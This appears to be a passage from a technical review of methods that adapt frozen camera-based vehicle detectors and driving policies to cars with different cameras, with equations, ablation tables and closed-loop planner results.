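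Pairs are also hard to obtain outside a simulator. Engineers would have to fit a real car with both sets of sensors or render one set's view from the other's recordings. In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) obtained pairs for simple video games by replaying the same actions with different graphics or by recolouring the images. Replaying actions works only if events unfold identically each time, which doesn't happen in real traffic.

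Their results also show that closely matched features do not guarantee good control. In a racing game without other cars, connecting an encoder to a controller from a separately trained agent gave a score of 175, and a linear map raised it to 822. In a spacecraft-landing game, the map again made matching features very similar, but the stitched agents scored only 19, compared with 221 for agents trained as a whole. Ricciardi and colleagues suggest that slight errors in the translated features made the spacecraft crash. Slight errors may also cause a crash when a car merges into a gap between two others.

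A stitcher trained on labels has a different weakness. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) found that training a stitcher to improve an image classifier's final answer can produce features unlike any that the receiving network normally computes, even when the answers are right. In driving, the convolutional stitcher learns through the map decoder, but the policy uses the features for a different purpose, so features that give a correct map could still mislead it. The high driving scores suggest that this was rare in the merging scenario, but it could be more common in others.

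Li and colleagues come closest to measuring missed vehicles in a test with encoders trained to detect objects. When they connected an encoder trained on nuScenes to the CARLA decoder, the combined detector had a mean average precision of zero without a stitcher and 0.391 with the convolutional one. The CARLA encoder scored 0.623, so the stitched detector was still much less accurate. They did not test how a car would drive with it.

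### Repairing a released detector on a new car

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu and colleagues introduced Released-to-Real, which repairs the detector's own features without labels or paired recordings. They tested it mainly on StreamPETR, a published detector that combines images from several cameras with a memory of earlier frames. The public version was trained on images from the nuScenes cameras. On a car with five different cameras, its mean average precision for vehicles was only 0.041, even with the correct camera positions and angles.

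The repair has three steps:

1. **Re-rendering.** Software redraws each image as a nuScenes camera in the same mounting position would have recorded it, with that camera's focal length and image centre.
2. **Spatial correction.** The researchers find the part of the features that depends only on the position in the image, and replace it with a version suited to the new camera height.
3. **Temporal correction.** The detector updates its memory at the interval it learned from, half a second, although the new cameras record ten frames a second.

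The spatial correction is necessary because the detector partly judges distance from how far down the image an object appears. On a flat road, a level camera at height $h$ with focal length $f$ shows a point on the ground at distance $D$ at

$$y = \frac{fh}{D}$$

pixels below the horizon. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a camera 1.5 metres above the road shows a point 20 metres away 75 pixels below the horizon. A camera at 1.8 metres shows the same point 90 pixels below. A detector that learned from the lower camera would place it only 16.7 metres away.

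To isolate this learned link between row and distance, Zhu and colleagues gave the detector images without recognisable content. Some were random noise, and others were real photographs with their layout scrambled. They averaged the resulting features. Anything specific to one image tends to cancel out, which leaves a pattern $P_s$ that varies mainly from row to row. They then stretched the part of the pattern below the horizon to suit the new camera height, which gave $P_t$, and corrected the features $F$ of each real image:

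$$\bar{F} = F - P_s + P_t$$

In the example, the pattern for row 75 belongs at row 90. If a feature at row 90 is 0.9, and the pattern's value is 0.7 at row 90 and 0.6 at row 75, the corrected feature is $0.9 - 0.7 + 0.6 = 0.8$. The 0.2 that comes from the image content stays the same.

The formula treats position and content as separate amounts that can be added, which is only approximately true inside a neural network. The correction's measured effect was also modest. On a car with one camera, it raised the detector's distance estimates for vehicles within 10 metres from 92% to 95% of the true distance.

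The temporal correction deals with a mismatch in frame rate. A memory of four frames covers two seconds if the frames are half a second apart, but only 0.4 seconds at ten frames a second. Zhu and colleagues ran five copies of the memory, each starting a tenth of a second after the last, so that each copy received frames half a second apart while the detector still reported vehicles in every frame. Running the detector only twice a second would also have restored the interval, but it would have delayed the response to new vehicles.

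### How much each step contributes

The researchers added the steps one at a time, with the detector's weights frozen throughout. The table shows StreamPETR's mean average precision for vehicles.

| Steps applied | Car with one camera | Car with five cameras |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.014 | 0.041 |
| Re-rendering | 0.211 | 0.200 |
| Re-rendering and spatial correction | 0.243 | 0.207 |
| All three | 0.475 | 0.420 |

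On the five-camera car, re-rendering accounts for about 42% of the total gain, the spatial correction for 2% and the temporal correction for 56%. Re-rendering changes the images rather than the detector's internal features, so its share of the gain does not come from correcting representations. The shares might have differed if the researchers had added the steps in another order.

Another test supports the explanation for the temporal gain. The Autoware driving system uses its own version of this detector, trained on a different car. After the first two steps, this version scored 0.420 on the five-camera car when it updated its memory at every frame. Changing only the time stamps, so that the frames appeared to be half a second apart, gave 0.409. Making the memory cover two seconds but still updating it at every frame gave 0.437. Updating it every half second gave 0.481, so the interval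 between updates mattered most.

Sparse4D v3, another published detector, needed less repair because it uses the camera positions directly to look up image features. On the one-camera car, its precision rose from 0.392 to 0.467 after the repair. Each detector needs its own version of the spatial correction, because different designs store the camera's height in different places.

The detector still makes many errors at a precision of 0.420. The measure combines missed vehicles, false positives and misplaced boxes, so the tenfold improvement does not mean the detector finds ten times as many cars. The reference positions came from lidar tracks that an AI system had reviewed, and they may also contain errors.

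### Retraining the detector instead

Zhu and colleagues compared their repair with published retraining methods on public data, but they did not retrain a detector on their own cars. They took detectors trained on nuScenes and tested them on recordings from Waymo and Lyft cars. CoIn3D, which retrains a detector to cope with different cameras, is the closest comparison because it used the same type of single-frame detector.

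| Mean average precision for cars | Waymo | Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.048 | 0.013 |
| Frozen repair | 0.164 | 0.310 |
| Retraining with CoIn3D | 0.200 | 0.332 |

On both datasets, the frozen repair did slightly better than CoIn3D on a broader score that also counts accuracy in position, size and heading. Average precision is more relevant to missed vehicles, and retraining kept a small lead on that measure.

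Retraining can also make a planner less sensitive to where its cameras are mounted. VR-Drive trains on images rendered from many viewpoints. On the benchmark that Hashimoto and colleagues used, its path error rose only from 0.60 to 0.72 metres when the cameras moved by a metre. Correcting perception while leaving the policy frozen is most attractive when retraining is impractical, for example because developers have no labelled data from the new car or would have to repeat the safety testing of the whole policy.

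### Driving with the repaired detector

Zhu and colleagues tested whether better detection leads to better driving by passing the detections to two planners that take lists of objects as input, the rule-based PDM-Closed and the learned Diffusion Planner. In each 16-second simulated event, the planner controlled the ego vehicle while other road users followed their recorded paths. An event counted as a success if the ego vehicle avoided at-fault collisions, stayed on the road, obeyed the traffic rules and did not stall.

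| Source of the object list | PDM-Closed: success | PDM-Closed: collisions | Diffusion Planner: success | Diffusion Planner: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True objects in camera view | 89.7% | 6.9% | 56.8% | 29.5% |
| StreamPETR, unrepaired | 71.4% | 25.8% | 48.0% | 38.3% |
| StreamPETR, repaired | 79.9% | 15.2% | 60.7% | 25.8% |
| Sparse4D v3, unrepaired | 79.9% | 17.0% | 56.1% | 31.0% |
| Sparse4D v3, repaired | 80.5% | 15.2% | 58.0% | 27.3% |
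| Autoware's detector, unrepaired | 76.3% | 19.9% | 59.4% | 26.9% |
| Autoware's detector, repaired | 82.4% | 12.7% | 58.9% | 27.2% |

The results with PDM-Closed are good evidence that the repair helps. Collisions fell for all three detectors. For StreamPETR, they fell by 10.6 percentage points, more than half of the difference between using the unrepaired detector and using true objects. However, PDM-Closed succeeded in 71.4% of events even with the unrepaired StreamPETR, which detected almost nothing correctly, so most events required little response to other vehicles.

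PDM-Closed succeeded in 89.7% of events with true objects, which is a reasonable estimate of the best it could do with better detection. Diffusion Planner succeeded more often with the repaired StreamPETR (60.7%) than with true objects (56.8%), so its rate with true objects is not a strict upper limit. Detection errors may sometimes have prevented a bad manoeuvre, or the difference may be due to chance. Diffusion Planner failed in more than 40% of events even with true objects, so its own weaknesses probably matter more than the detector's.

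The events also come from a single 51-minute drive, and a new one starts every second, so neighbouring events share up to 15 of their 16 seconds. Zhu and colleagues do not describe rendering new images when the ego vehicle left its recorded path, so the detections probably came from the original recording. If so, the test would not include detector misses caused by the ego vehicle's new position.

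The same study reports that a planner's success rate rose from 82.2% to 95.2%, but through retraining, not the frozen repair. This planner uses one camera and no list of detected objects. Zhu and colleagues trained it further on human driving from the new car, then used reinforcement learning to train a small set of added weights. They tested it in different simulations, which lasted four seconds and used AI-generated video. Before this training, they kept the planner frozen and only re-rendered its camera image, which raised its open-loop score from 0.623 to 0.691.

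### Which misses realignment can repair

Realignment can help when the encoder responds to a vehicle but later layers process that response incorrectly. Unlike editing a single vehicle's encoding, it doesn't require knowing which vehicle the policy missed or where that vehicle is going, because the same correction applies to every scene.

Updating a detector's memory less often can prevent some mispredictions. Sparse4D v3 updates a vehicle's speed by dividing the change in its measured position by the time between frames. A 10-centimetre position error makes a parked car appear to move at 1 metre per second when the frames are a tenth of a second apart, but at only 0.2 metres per second when they are half a second apart. On the new cameras, the detector gave parked vehicles a median speed of 0.41 metres per second. Updating its memory every half second removed this false motion.

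Realignment cannot recover a vehicle that left no trace in the features, because of the information limit described earlier. Adding $P_t - P_s$ changes the features by the same amount whether or not a car is there, so it can only make an existing trace easier to use. Re-rendering can remove a vehicle from the input. Most nuScenes cameras have a narrower field of view than the new ones, so re-rendering images to match them cuts off the edges, where a car may be pulling alongside.

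Stitching can also preserve the old encoder's misses. Suppose a new encoder detects a distant motorcycle that the old one missed. The target in the paired data is the old encoder's vector, which contains no motorcycle, so least squares pushes the stitcher to remove it. Training on true maps avoids this, because the correct map includes the motorcycle. Li and colleagues did not test whether stitching preserves the benefits of a better encoder. When each encoder used its own decoder in CARLA, map overlap was 0.556 to 0.604 for the new encoders trained there and 0.593 for the old encoder that most of them replaced.

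Realignment also doesn't change how the policy responds to a vehicle once it has the right information. If a policy ignored stationary cars before the update, restoring the old features will restore that behaviour too. Diffusion Planner had at-fault collisions in 29.5% of events even when it received the true position of every object in view, and preventing those collisions would require changing the planner.
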